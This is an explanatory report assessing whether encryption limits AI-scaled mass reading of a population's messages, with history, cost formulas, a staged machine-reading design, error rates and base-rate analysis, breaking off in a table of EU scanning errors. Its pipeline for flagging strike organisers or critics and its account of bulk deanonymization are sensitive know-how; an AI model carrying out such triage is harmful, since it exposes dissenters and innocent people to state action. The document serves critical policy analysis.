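# Encryption as a check on AI-scaled mass analysis of communications

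## Background: interception, encryption and the labour of reading

In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices hold the keys. The service that carries a message cannot read it, so it has no readable copy that the police, an intelligence agency or a thief could obtain. Governments have asked for ways around such encryption since the early 1990s, usually citing a suspect whose messages an officer with a warrant cannot read. Language models have extended the issue beyond individual suspects. They transcribe, translate, sort and summarise text at very low cost, so a state that holds a whole population's readable messages could now search and analyse all of them.

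### How a message travels

A message typed on a phone goes first by radio or Wi-Fi to a mobile or internet company, then over the long-distance cables of the internet's backbone to the messaging service's servers. From there it takes a similar route to the recipient's phone. An eavesdropper can copy it at any of these points. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026), by two long-standing critics of state surveillance, lists taps on the backbone among the mass techniques that American agencies adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An agency can also compel the messaging company to help, or break into one of the phones at either end (the endpoints).

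Most services today use at least encryption in transit, which protects each leg of the trip separately. The phone scrambles the message, the company's server unscrambles it, and the server scrambles it again before sending it to the recipient. Someone tapping the cable gets unreadable data, but the company has the message in plaintext (readable form) and can search it or give it to the police. Ordinary email works this way.

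With end-to-end encryption, the server never has the key. Philip Zimmermann, who had released the free email encryption program PGP two years earlier, explained to a committee of the US Congress how two strangers can communicate this way (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993). Each user has a public key and a matching secret key, and whatever one key locks, only the other can open. Anyone can look up the recipient's public key and lock a message with it, but the secret key that opens the message never leaves the recipient's device. A company that carries the message, or an agency that taps the company's cables, gets only the locked version.

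### The vocabulary of access

A message's content is what it says, and its metadata includes who sent it to whom, when, from where and how large it was. End-to-end encryption hides the content but leaves much of the metadata visible. Opponents of weakening encryption make this point too. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Privacy, power, and encryption* cites the metadata that investigators can still obtain as a reason why encryption has not blinded them.

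Lawful access is the legal power of police or intelligence agencies to obtain communications or stored data. It assumes that someone has the data in usable form. When only the users do, governments have asked for exceptional access, a technical arrangement that lets the state read encrypted messages without the users' keys or consent. An early example was the Clipper chip of 1993. According to Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP*, the US government wanted manufacturers to build this encryption chip into secure phones, while it kept a copy of every chip's key.

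In targeted interception, an agency first names a person, an address or a number, and collects only the data tied to it. In bulk interception, it collects in quantity and selects afterwards. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, described a programme of each kind in *The National Security Agency* (2013), a memo it published that August in response to leaks about its work. Under one law, its analysts listed the email addresses and phone numbers of foreigners abroad, and American companies had to supply the associated communications. Under another, phone companies had to supply the metadata of calls to, from and within the United States, and analysts could search those records only by starting from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist organisation. Until Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015, the agency held all of these records,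 and only rules and the access controls that enforced them kept analysts from seeing most of them.

### When people did the reading

Before language models, a state that had collected plaintext still had to find people to read it. East Germany went further than almost any other state in recruiting them. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German authority that kept the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, or one employee or collaborator for every 57.

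Even so, the Stasi had to choose what to examine. Its officers, dressed in postal uniforms, sat in hidden rooms in all 15 of the country's letter-sorting offices and filtered all the mail by set criteria. Only some categories, such as international post and letters to or from East Berlin, were routinely checked more closely, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. Telephones were harder to monitor. In the early 1980s the tapping department took on so much work against the West that it lacked the staff and equipment to carry out its orders at home, according to the commentary on another document in Stasi-Mediathek. In 1983 the ministry moved the Western work elsewhere. The BStU writes of "total surveillance", which may be a fair description of the Stasi's reach but overstates how much it read.

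If each person in a country of 50 million sends 40 messages a day, the country produces 2 billion messages a day. At about 15 tokens per message, that is 30 billion tokens, or 22.5 billion words. A token is the unit of text in which language models read and are priced, and is about three quarters of an English word. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words, so reading one day's messages once would take 187,500 readers, or over 300,000 employees after allowing for weekends and holidays. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to inhabitants, this country would have about 284,000 officers. A police state could therefore just about read everyone's texts if its entire secret police did nothing else, and no reader would know what the others had seen. Human reading on this scale was ruinously expensive, which in practice protected people almost as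 well as if it had been impossible.

The NSA's memo suggests that the same limit applies in the internet age. The agency put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and reported that it "touches" 1.6% of this and selects 0.025% of that part for review. It concluded that its analysts look at 0.00004% of the world's traffic, less than one part in a million. That figure is too low by a factor of ten, because the two percentages multiply to 0.0004%, or four parts in a million. Dark Reading's *NSA*, a news report on the memo, put the reviewed amount at about 7,250 gigabytes a day, which fits the corrected figure.

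The share of bytes reviewed is also a poor guide to the share of messages reviewed, because text takes up far less space than video. At about 60 bytes each, all 2 billion daily messages in the invented country would total about 120 gigabytes. The NSA's reviewed portion was about sixty times that, though much of it was surely something other than short texts. The memo is good evidence that the agency collected far more than its analysts examined, but poor evidence that they examined few people's messages.

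Better evidence comes from the FBI, whose backlog outside auditors counted. The FBI's linguists are the first to hear intercepted calls in foreign languages. They must sort through thousands of hours to find what matters, and must catch coded words from speakers who suspect a tap, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) explains. A further audit in 2009, which the same office summarised in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010), found that the backlog had not gone away:

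| Material the FBI collected | Collected | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism and counterintelligence audio, fiscal years 2003–2008 | 4.8 million hours | 1.2 million hours (25%) |
| Electronic files, fiscal years 2006–2008 | 46 million | 14.2 million (31%) |

Playing the unheard recordings once would have kept 600 people busy for a year, at 2,000 working hours each. Meanwhile, the number of FBI linguists fell from 1,338 in March 2005 to 1,298 in September 2008, and hiring a contract linguist took about 19 months.

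The Department of Justice (2010) disputed the size of the backlog in a statement to Congress. It argued that the auditors had counted duplicates as unreviewed, that software already ranked the electronic files so that staff could skip the unpromising ones, and that the FBI had reviewed more than 99% of its counterterrorism audio. It conceded that the FBI did not have the people to listen to all the counterintelligence recordings, which made up over 80% of the audio, "due to their sheer volume". The department added that the FBI archives everything and can review it later, which matters more now than it did in 2010 because machines can transcribe recordings that nobody had time to hear.

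### The argument from two limits

The case for treating encryption as a check on mass analysis by AI goes in four steps.

1. To read a population's messages, a state needs the messages as plaintext, and it needs readers who can make sense of them.
2. In the past the shortage of readers did much of the protecting. The Stasi had the letters and the FBI had the recordings, and neither had the staff to go through them all.
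3. Machine reading, meaning the use of language models to transcribe, translate, sort, summarise or answer questions about communications, removes that shortage. A state can run as many copies of a model as it will pay for, and the price is low.
4. The supply of plaintext is then the limit that remains, and for private messages end-to-end encryption is the main thing holding it.

If this is right, a measure that makes plaintext easier to get has a greater effect today than it would have had in 1993 or 2009, when most of the extra plaintext would have added to the backlog of unread material.

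The first two steps are fairly solid. The third is a factual claim about cost and accuracy, and it fails if the machines are too expensive or wrong so often that people must check most of what they flag. The fourth can be challenged in two ways. States may get enough plaintext from endpoints, backups or services without end-to-end encryption, so that encryption limits them less than it seems to. Or the law may restrain mass reading well enough by itself, in which case encryption hinders investigators and adds little protection.

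### From driftnets to mass spying

The germ of the argument is older than language models. Zimmermann told Congress in October 1993 that opening letters and listening to calls was like fishing with a hook and line, one fish at a time, and that "fortunately for freedom and democracy" such labour did not scale. Scanning email for keywords was like driftnet fishing. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, which dates from 1991 and which Zimmermann updated in 1999, the same comparison supports a piece of arithmetic. American courts then authorised about a thousand wiretaps a year. The FBI had asked for the capacity to tap 1% of all calls in major cities at once, and Zimmermann could not see how it would hire enough agents to listen to them. The only plausible use of such capacity was automated voice recognition, and the only way to "hold the line" was strong cryptography. (The FBI's own explanation was that it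 needed the capacity to plan for the future. Congress rejected the plan.)

Zimmermann was right about the structure but about thirty years early. Computers of the 1990s could match words, but they could not tell a threat from a joke or follow a conversation that avoided the obvious terms. Sixteen years after the testimony, the FBI still had recordings that nobody had listened to, which shows how much the work still depended on people.

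In the December 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while a detective who spies plants a bug and reports what the person said. Phones, payment cards and cheap storage had already made mass surveillance possible, but spying still needed someone to listen. Schneier argues that models that summarise meetings and sort millions of conversations by topic remove that need, and that stored conversations can be searched after the fact. An official could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month, whether anyone told a given person to do what they did, or who is planning to attend a protest.

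Schneier's distinction is close to the one between metadata and content, though surveillance in this sense also includes movements and purchases. *AI and Spying*, published in a law journal in 2026, restates the case with few changes. By then there were examples. In a June post, Schneier (2026) discusses intelligence officers who search city video with plain-language requests, such as one for two men handing a bag to each other.

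Both essays are arguments that include no prices or error rates, and neither mentions encryption. Schneier concedes that the tools miss things and make mistakes, as people do. He proposes a ban on mass spying and strong privacy law, but has little hope of either because so little has been done about mass surveillance. The link to encryption comes from combining Schneier's account of the readers with Zimmermann's account of the plaintext.

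### Limits that nobody enacted

The shortage of readers was what legal theory calls a structural constraint, a physical or technical fact that makes an intrusion difficult. Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that much of what people think of as their privacy has always rested on such constraints rather than on law. Some constraints are explicit, because somebody built them for the purpose. Surden's examples are a fence and an encryption algorithm. Others are latent by-products of the state of technology. Paper court files, for instance, were open to anyone, but finding a private detail in them took a trip to the records office and days of turning pages. That effort largely protected the details until courts put the files online in searchable form.

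Latent constraints can disappear suddenly, without anyone deciding to remove them. Surden compares their loss to the repeal of a privacy law, except that a repeal involves a vote and people know what they have lost. The labour of reading intercepted messages fits this description closely, since no legislature decided that the police should leave a quarter of their recordings unheard.

Surden also explains that a law is an imperfect replacement for a structural constraint, because a law only threatens a penalty after the forbidden act, while a structural constraint prevents it. Zimmermann had made a related point about wiretapping equipment, which can last for generations while "laws and policies can change overnight". A structural safeguard is a limit on power that comes from what is practically possible and does not depend on officials obeying a rule. End-to-end encryption is a structural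 safeguard that people can choose to keep or remove.

The same theory gives two reasons for caution. First, structural constraints block harmless and desirable conduct along with harmful conduct. Encryption, for example, stops officers whether or not they have a valid warrant. When a latent constraint fails, Surden suggests that lawmakers identify the conduct they object to and write a new rule against only that. Second, encryption can fail as technology improves. Zimmermann's testimony described a design for a million-dollar machine that would break the US government's encryption standard of the time in an average of three and a half hours.

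### Questions for an assessor

Anyone judging a demand for access to encrypted communications needs answers to the following questions, and each answer affects the later ones.

1. What would it cost to read a whole population's messages by machine?
2. How often would the machines be wrong, and how many innocent people would they flag?
3. What do governments already do with AI and the communications they hold?
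4. Which data does encryption protect, and which does it leave readable?
5. Could the state use the proposed form of access on everyone, or only on a few people at a time?
6. Can AI break encryption or find a way round it?
7. What do the law and AI companies' contracts forbid, and who could change those terms?
8. Does encryption limit the concentration of political power, or do other things matter more?
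9. What do investigators and the public lose when messages stay unreadable?

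## Estimating the cost of reading a whole population's messages

At current list prices, a small language model could read every message in a country of 50 million people for about $3,000 a day. A closer reading of flagged people's messages would cost several times as much, and paying officers to follow up would cost more than all the computing. These estimates are for a state that already holds the messages in plaintext.

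### The stages of a machine-reading system

An agency would waste money by running its best model on every message. A sensible system screens all messages with cheap programs and uses expensive ones only on the few that remain.

1. A speech-recognition model turns phone calls and voice notes into text and marks who spoke when.
2. A translation model puts foreign-language material into the officers' own language. Language models can read many languages directly, so this can wait until an officer needs to see the text.
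3. An embedding model converts each message into a long list of numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The stored lists form a semantic index.
4. A search program converts an officer's question into numbers in the same way and retrieves the messages closest to it. This is semantic search. A language model then reads those messages and answers the question.
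5. A small, cheap model does the triage, which means ranking messages or people by how much attention they should get. It reads everything and compares it with written instructions, for example to flag anyone who seems to be organising a strike.
6. A stronger model examines the flagged people's older messages and drops the cases that have an innocent explanation.
7. The same model summarises each remaining case for an officer and attaches the messages that support it.
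8. Linking software works out which phone numbers, accounts and nicknames belong to one person, and whom that person deals with.

Linking messages can reveal things that no single message contains. To uncover how an organisation works, Schneier suggests looking for someone who gives similar instructions to a group of people, and then for everyone the group passes them on to. To find a person's confidants, an analyst can look for the people they tell secrets to.

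Keyword selection, the older alternative, uses a computer to compare each message with a list of words, phone numbers or addresses and keep the matches. It costs even less than a small language model and works very well for phone numbers and addresses, but badly for ordinary speech. A list that includes "bomb" catches people who say that a film bombed and misses plotters who agree to call the bomb a cake. Schneier calls the word-based censorship of Chinese social media coarse and easy to bypass. An officer using keywords also has to guess in advance which words the suspects will use, while a language model can work from a description of what to look for.

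### The formula

The daily cost of the computing has two parts:

people × messages per person × tokens per message × price per token
+ people × share flagged × price of one closer reading

The first part of the cost is for the small model to read everything once. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. Reading the invented country's 30 billion daily tokens costs $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million a year, which is about 2 cents per inhabitant per year. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of reading more messages once the system exists, is about $1 per 670,000 messages.

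The actual cost would be a little different because the model also needs instructions and must output a verdict. If it reads each person's messages for the day (600 tokens) separately, with 500 tokens of instructions each time, the instructions add $2,500. Output costs five times as much as input, but a ten-token verdict on each person adds only $250. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently processed, such as repeated instructions. A later version of its price list also takes 40% off background jobs that can wait up to eight hours, and adds 10% for servers that meet the US government's cloud security standard. With these adjustments, the first reading costs about $2,000 to $6,000 a day. If the model also used 500 tokens of reasoning per person before each verdict, that would add $12,500.

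The second part of the formula depends on how many people the small model flags and how thoroughly the stronger model checks them. Suppose the small model flags 1% of the population each day, and the stronger model reads each flagged person's last 30 days of messages (18,000 tokens) and writes a 500-token summary. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so each check costs 4.1 cents. Checking 500,000 people costs $20,500 a day, almost seven times the cost of having the small model read everyone's messages.

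The two parts together cost $23,500 a day, or $8.6 million a year.

Once the index exists, answering an officer's question costs even less. If a search for messages discussing a strike retrieves the 2,000 closest matches, GPT-6 Sol can read them and write a page about them for about 7 cents.

### What people would cost instead

The country would need about 214,000 human readers if each worked seven hours a day instead of eight without a break, and more if they took weekends and holidays off.

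Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. At that rate the readers would cost $75 million a day, 25,000 times the price of the small model's first reading. Even a state that paid its readers $2 an hour would spend a thousand times as much on them as on the model.

### Phone calls

Calls cost more because a machine has to transcribe them first. If each person spends ten minutes a day on the phone with someone else in the country, that makes 250 million minutes of audio a day, or 4.2 million hours, since each call involves two people. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts run to about 50 billion tokens, which the small model could process for $5,000.

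The transcription itself would cost far more than that. At an assumed 10 cents per hour of audio, it would cost $417,000 a day, or about $150 million a year. A tenfold error in this assumption would change the bill almost tenfold, so any estimate of the cost of monitoring a phone network needs an accurate price for speech recognition. An agency could save money by transcribing only some calls, such as those of people its triage model had already flagged.

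Human listeners would still be much more expensive. They cannot skim a recording as they can a page, so the country would need about 595,000 of them, each listening for seven hours a day. At 10 cents an hour, it would cost $120,000 to transcribe by machine the 1.2 million hours of audio that the FBI had left unreviewed by 2008.

### Which inputs matter

Every input in the example is uncertain, and some are guesses. The table starts from the $23,500 a day for text messages and varies each input tenfold in both directions while holding the others fixed.

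| Input | Value used | Daily cost if ten times lower | Daily cost if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 million | $2,350 | $235,000 |
| Messages per person per day | 40 | $4,600 | $212,500 |
| Tokens per message | 15 | $4,600 | $212,500 |
| Price of the first reading | 10 cents per million tokens | $20,800 | $50,500 |
| Share of people flagged per day | 1% | $5,050 | $208,000 |
| Price of one closer reading | 4.1 cents | $5,050 | $208,000 |

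The price of the small model matters least, although arguments about cheap AI focus mostly on it. The volume of messages matters a lot, but an analyst can estimate it fairly well from telecoms statistics. The share of people flagged also matters and is hard to know in advance, because it depends on what the agency is looking for and how often the model is wrong.

A tenfold error in any one input would not make the system unaffordable for a state. Even if the flagged share and the price of closer reading were both ten times higher, the computing would cost about $750 million a year, or $15 per inhabitant. The result is more sensitive to the cost of obtaining each message in readable form, which the formula sets at zero. If encryption or the design of an access system added one cent per message, the country's bill would rise by $20 million a day.

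### Falling prices

The price of the first reading fell by about 90% during 2026. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest new model, by roughly 80% to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The cut would have reduced the cost of the example country's first reading from about $30,000 a day to $6,000. OpenAI then halved the price again with GPT-6 Luna. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, October 2026) reports a similar drop at a competitor, with Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 costing 90% less than its predecessor for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* promotes the cheaper models for large-scale document analysis and for classifying conversations with customers, which is technically much the same job as triage.

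*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, provides the best evidence on the longer trend. It tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, on a PhD-level science exam, it fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question.

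The price of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that it falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Sorting short messages is a relatively old ability, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. At that rate, the first reading would cost about $640 a day next year, down from $3,000.

These rates are uncertain. The tests do not include sorting chat messages, and Roodman and Bye describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the annual price decline that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the decline. That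 may be true, but the table shows that a tenfold rise in the small model's price would bring the daily bill to only about $50,000.

The first reading is already so cheap that further price cuts will mostly improve the quality of the reading. OpenAI's top GPT-6 model, Astra, costs a hundred times as much as Luna. Using it to read everyone's messages would cost $300,000 a day, which a large state could already afford. If the price of that level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, the same reading will cost $23,000 a day, about as much as the whole two-stage system does now.

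### Storage, secure computers and staff

The formula leaves out several costs, of which storage is the smallest. A year's messages fit in 44 terabytes of disk, which would cost about $1,100 at an assumed $25 per terabyte. A semantic index with 1,000 one-byte numbers for each message would need about 730 terabytes a year, costing $18,000. Compressed recordings of every phone call would need about 11,000 terabytes, costing about $270,000. Backups and faster storage could multiply these figures several times, and storage would still be a minor cost.

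Secure computing is a bigger obstacle. Intelligence agencies do not send secret material to a commercial service over the internet, so they cannot just pay the list price. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from May, describes a chip shortage at the CIA and the NSA. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed an Nvidia chip that the agencies' classified networks lacked. That chip needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling, and classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones, so companies cannot quickly convert one into the other. The White House approved a request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to approve, and moved $800 million from elsewhere to get some capacity sooner.

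Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, cited this news in a letter to the leaders of Congress and argued that the government had invested too little in computers it controls. OpenAI stands to gain from such spending, but the reported shortage supports the argument. The industry has begun to respond. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that two American companies plan to run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work.

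The shortage limits the use of the newest and largest models more than it limits mass reading. To keep up with 30 billion tokens a day, a system must process about 350,000 tokens a second. If one chip running a small model handles 10,000 tokens a second, the system needs 35 chips. If a chip handles only 1,000, it needs 350. An agency could also use older chips and a model whose weights anyone can download. It could therefore go ahead with the triage during a shortage of the best chips, though the closer reading would be delayed.

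The largest cost omitted so far is staff. Suppose the stronger model dismisses 99% of the 500,000 people flagged each day and passes the other 5,000 to officers, who spend an hour on each. That would take about 700 officers working seven hours a day and, at Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, cost $250,000 a day, over ten times as much as all the computing. Surveillance teams, arrests and trials would add far more. The NSA hopes to reduce its analysts' share of the work, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

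The cost of staff protects people only when the state requires a human to check each case. A government that automatically froze bank accounts or blocked travel whenever a model flagged someone would avoid most of that cost and punish many innocent people. A government also doesn't have to follow up every flag. If it wants the names of the 200 people organising a protest movement, it can ignore the rest of the list.

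### When a fall in cost changes the legal question

Bankston and Soltani, a lawyer and a technologist, calculated similar costs for an older form of surveillance, tracking a person's movements. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The majority reached this conclusion because the police had physically attached the device to the car. Five justices also objected, in separate opinions, to the long tracking itself. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

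Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani supplied them:

| Method of tracking | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, with two agents in one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

They proposed a rule of thumb that if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the law should replace the lost practical constraint with a legal one. The rule fits the court's decisions on tracking cars on public roads. In 1983 the court allowed the police to use a beeper, which cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of about 2.5. GPS made 28 days of tracking almost 300 times cheaper than it was with a beeper.

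The estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the data. Leaving out review time makes GPS look cheaper than it is, because agents who tail a car see where it goes as they drive, while someone has to look through a GPS log afterwards. But GPS would still be far cheaper if an agent spent ten hours on the log. A month's tracking would then cost $740 instead of $240, compared with $184,800 for the five cars.

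The rule itself is easier to dispute. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rule is also stricter than Alito's position. He accepted short-term tracking on public streets, but GPS is 11 times cheaper than a beeper over even a single day, which exceeds the threshold. Another objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary efficiency and object only to a radical increase in police power without a new legal limit to match.

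They wrote only about location, though they hoped the test would prove useful for other techniques. Applying it to messages requires adding the cost of reviewing information to the cost of acquiring it, which was all they counted. Language models make reviewing cheaper without changing the cost of interception, so a court that counted only acquisition would see no change in cost.

The answer also depends on what the system is compared with. Bankston and Soltani would compare a new technique with the generation of technology just before it, which for messages might be keyword selection. A language model costs more than a keyword list, so on that comparison the test would find nothing to correct. But the police could never learn what people meant from a keyword list. They needed human readers for that, and the example system is about 270 times cheaper than human readers, even including the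 cost of the closer reading and the 700 officers.

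## Measuring how often machine readers are wrong

A machine reader can be nearly useless for finding a few hundred plotters but very good at listing a million critics of the government, even if its error rate is the same in both searches. Error rates also vary a great deal between tasks, so a claim that a system is "95% accurate" means little if we don't know the task.

An assessor needs two rates. The detection rate is the share of the people sought whom the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. An officer with a list of flagged names will mostly want to know what share of them are right. That share is the system's precision, which depends on both rates and on how common the targeted trait is.

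### Transcription and translation

Engineers measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Even a low rate can leave errors in many sentences. If errors fall at random on 5% of words, only 60% of ten-word sentences come out perfect, and at 20% only 11% do. The surrounding words often make the gist clear, but they don't reveal a garbled name or number or a missing "not", and investigators often need those details. Noisy lines and strong accents raise the error rate, so results from clean studio recordings are a poor guide to accuracy on tapped calls.

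Translation models learn from written text, so they tend to do worse in languages with little text online. An agency with no speakers of such a language has nobody who would notice the mistakes, since a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a right one.

Code words are a different problem, because even a perfect translation of "bring the cake" won't reveal that the cake is a bomb. Only the context can give the speakers away, for instance if nobody involved has a birthday. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a critical article, accepts that language models can interpret colloquial and allusive language in ways that earlier tools could not, but that claim doesn't include an error rate. An assessor should ask for error rates on real intercepted material, separately for each language and dialect, because an average can hide a minority whose calls the system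 gets badly wrong.

### Classification

Triage is a classification task in which the model reads a text and decides whether it fits a description. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cheap models on tasks of this kind. One test asked whether students' chemistry answers contained particular points, and another whether a chatbot's replies to health questions met set criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the small model in the cost estimate, agreed with the human markers 78% of the time on chemistry and 70% on health. Four rival models scored between 75% and 81%.

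More expensive models can do much better, but not on everything. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave pairs of chatbot replies to leading models from three companies and asked which reply was better. On average, the models matched the reference answer 92% of the time for one set of pairs and 71% for a second set, which dealt with safety.

Some of these "errors" are cases on which reasonable people disagree, and a search for "extremists" would also turn up such cases. None of the tests used private messages, but the results are still a reason to doubt any supplier who promises 99% accuracy on a loosely worded category.

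### Inferring traits and identities

A model can also work out things that a writer never states. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models real Reddit users' posts and asked them to infer the users' personal details. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the test set as 520 profiles that people had labelled with eight traits, including age, income, birthplace and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. Because people assigned the labels, the score measures agreement with human labellers more than accuracy about the users.

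*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) later applied trait inference to Jev, a cheap commercial model that picks answers from a fixed list instead of writing text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues went beyond inferring traits to identifying individual people.

Their first experiment used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which give real names and careers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent identified 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

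A second experiment worked in bulk, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News:

1. A model summarised the personal details in each account's posts.
2. A semantic search picked the 100 closest accounts for each LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checked that choice and gave a confidence score, and the system kept only matches above a chosen score.

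The system found 45% of the people when its threshold was set so that 99% of its matches were right. An older statistical method found 0.1%. When the threshold was lowered so that 90% of its matches were right, the new system found about 55%. Lermen and colleagues project that this share would fall to 45% with a million candidate accounts and 27% with 100 million. Their projection would be about 30% for a pool the size of the example country.

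The results depend on who is in the test. People who link their forum account to their CV are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding. On a harder task, matching Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in specialist ones, the system matched only 2.8% of users at 99% precision. People who said more were easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users with one film in common between the two sets of comments, and 48% of those with ten or more.

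In the main tests, every person searched for was also certain to be in the pool. If only one in ten were there, and the system made wrong guesses as often as before, the setting that had been 90% right would be right less than half the time, while the 99% setting would still be right about 91% of the time. An agency that wants to identify the people behind anonymous accounts can therefore get a fairly reliable list of names if it accepts a short one.

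### The base-rate sum

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait being searched for. Suppose the country of 50 million contains 500 people plotting an attack, and a system detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Those rates are far better than the classification results above. The system would catch 495 plotters but also flag about 50,000 other people, so about 1% of the people it flagged would be plotters.

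Now suppose the government uses the same system to look for its critics, of whom there are a million. It finds 990,000 of them and wrongly flags 49,000 other people, so 95% of its flags are right.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

| Target | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags right |
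|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 plotters | 99% | 0.1% | 495 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 1 million critics | 99% | 0.1% | 990,000 | 49,000 | 95% |
| 500 plotters | 90% | 1% | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 million critics | 90% | 1% | 900,000 | 490,000 | 65% |
| 500 plotters | 90% | 10% | 450 | 5 million | 0.009% |
| 1 million critics | 90% | 10% | 900,000 | 4.9 million | 16% |

For half of the better system's flags to be correct, about 50,000 people must have the trait it is looking for. To reach the same precision in a search for 500 plotters, the system's false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

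These figures weaken the case for mass reading as a way to stop rare crimes, but they don't refute it. The system narrows 50 million suspects to about 50,000 and misses only five plotters. The 700 officers in the cost estimate could spend an hour on each flagged person in about ten working days, and an agency that feared a massacre might think that worthwhile. But an hour is rarely enough to clear someone of plotting, and the search would put 50,000 innocent people under investigation. If the agency ran it every day and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 1.5 million innocent people in a month.

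Errors protect dissenters far less. In the last row of the table, most flags are wrong even for critics, so a bad enough system would protect them somewhat. But critics tend to repeat their views, often openly, while plotters hide theirs. The government can wait until someone has criticised it in ten messages before listing them, which removes many accidental matches. It may also care little about the people it lists by mistake.

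Ball (2026) observes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it does not work as intended. Ball, who reported on the Snowden leaks about the NSA, recalls that the agency struggled to give Congress examples of success and could point only to an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. That record is a good argument against a counterterrorism programme, but it offers little reassurance to people organising a protest.

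### Error rates from scanning in Europe

Companies that scanned Europeans' messages have reported some error rates from real use. From 2021 until April 2026, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law let messaging and email services scan for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the rates that companies reported:

| Company | Flags or decisions that proved wrong, 2023 | 2024 | What counted as wrong |
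|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Human reviewers did not confirm the flag |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Meta reversed its decision after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Moderators took no action |

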